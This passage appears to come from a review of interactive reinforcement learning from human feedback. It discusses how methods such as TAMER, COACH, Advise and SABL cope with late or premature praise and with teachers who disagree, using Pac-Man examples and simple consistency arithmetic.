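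Fading the counts would also help here, with the same drawback as before. Pref-GUIDE's short comparison windows remove the effect of slow changes in standards, but they also remove the information that the agent's behaviour improved over time.

COACH is not a safe default either, because people keep praising actions the agent has already mastered, and a long eligibility trace can then bring back the loops. Zhang and colleagues suggest a method that infers the type of teacher from the feedback. I-SABL infers how a teacher uses silence, but it does not consider whether a mark is a label or a comparison with current behaviour.

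### Late marks

TAMER and COACH allow for late reactions, but as a result they give some credit to actions the teacher did not mean to judge. Advise and SABL assign all the feedback to the latest action.

The harm from late marks depends on what the agent does next. Suppose a teacher's marks are right 90% of the time when they arrive on time, but 30% arrive late and are applied to the following action. If that action is as likely to be right as wrong, regardless of the action before it, a late mark is correct half the time. The overall consistency falls to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, which Advise can handle.

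But agents often repeat the same sequence of actions. If Pac-Man always takes a wasted step after escaping the ghost, late praise for the escape will land on the wasted step every time. The timing error then acts like a repeated mistake, and more marks make it worse. SABL counts only the last mark on each action, but this does not help, because the late mark may be the only one the wasted step receives.

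Slowing the agent down removes most of the problem, as in the rat task and the paused Pac-Man videos. But it makes teaching slower and is impossible for a robot that has to keep its balance.

People also sometimes give praise too early, to encourage a future action, and none of these methods allows for that. Cederborg and colleagues report that teachers did this less when Thomaz and Breazeal gave them a separate button for encouragement. Such a button is simple to add, but people have to learn another control.

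### Disagreement between teachers

Disagreement between two competent teachers can do as much damage as one teacher's carelessness. Suppose routes A and B are equally good and C leads to the ghost. One teacher marks A "good" five times and B "bad" five times, and the other does the reverse. If Advise pools their marks, all three actions have a net count of zero and a probability of one third, so the agent treats the two good routes the same as the route to the ghost.

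If each teacher had praised their own route and said nothing about the other, A and B would both have a count of +5. At a consistency of 0.8, the probability of C would be about 1 in 2,000. Teachers who disagree therefore do less harm by praising actions they like than by punishing actions they would not have taken. This is a reason to ask teachers to approve any good action, although Sahni and colleagues found that a single agent sometimes learned faster from a teacher who insisted on one route.

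Keeping a separate consistency for each teacher breaks the tie, but not always fairly. If the agent happens to succeed with A first, Yamagata and colleagues' system will start to treat the teacher who prefers A as reliable and the other as unreliable. Because it averages consistency over all states, it may then discount or even reverse the second teacher's good marks in other states.

COBOT avoided some of this by keeping each user's preferences separate. That works when people want different things and the agent can serve them at different times, but it leaves the agent with little feedback from each person.
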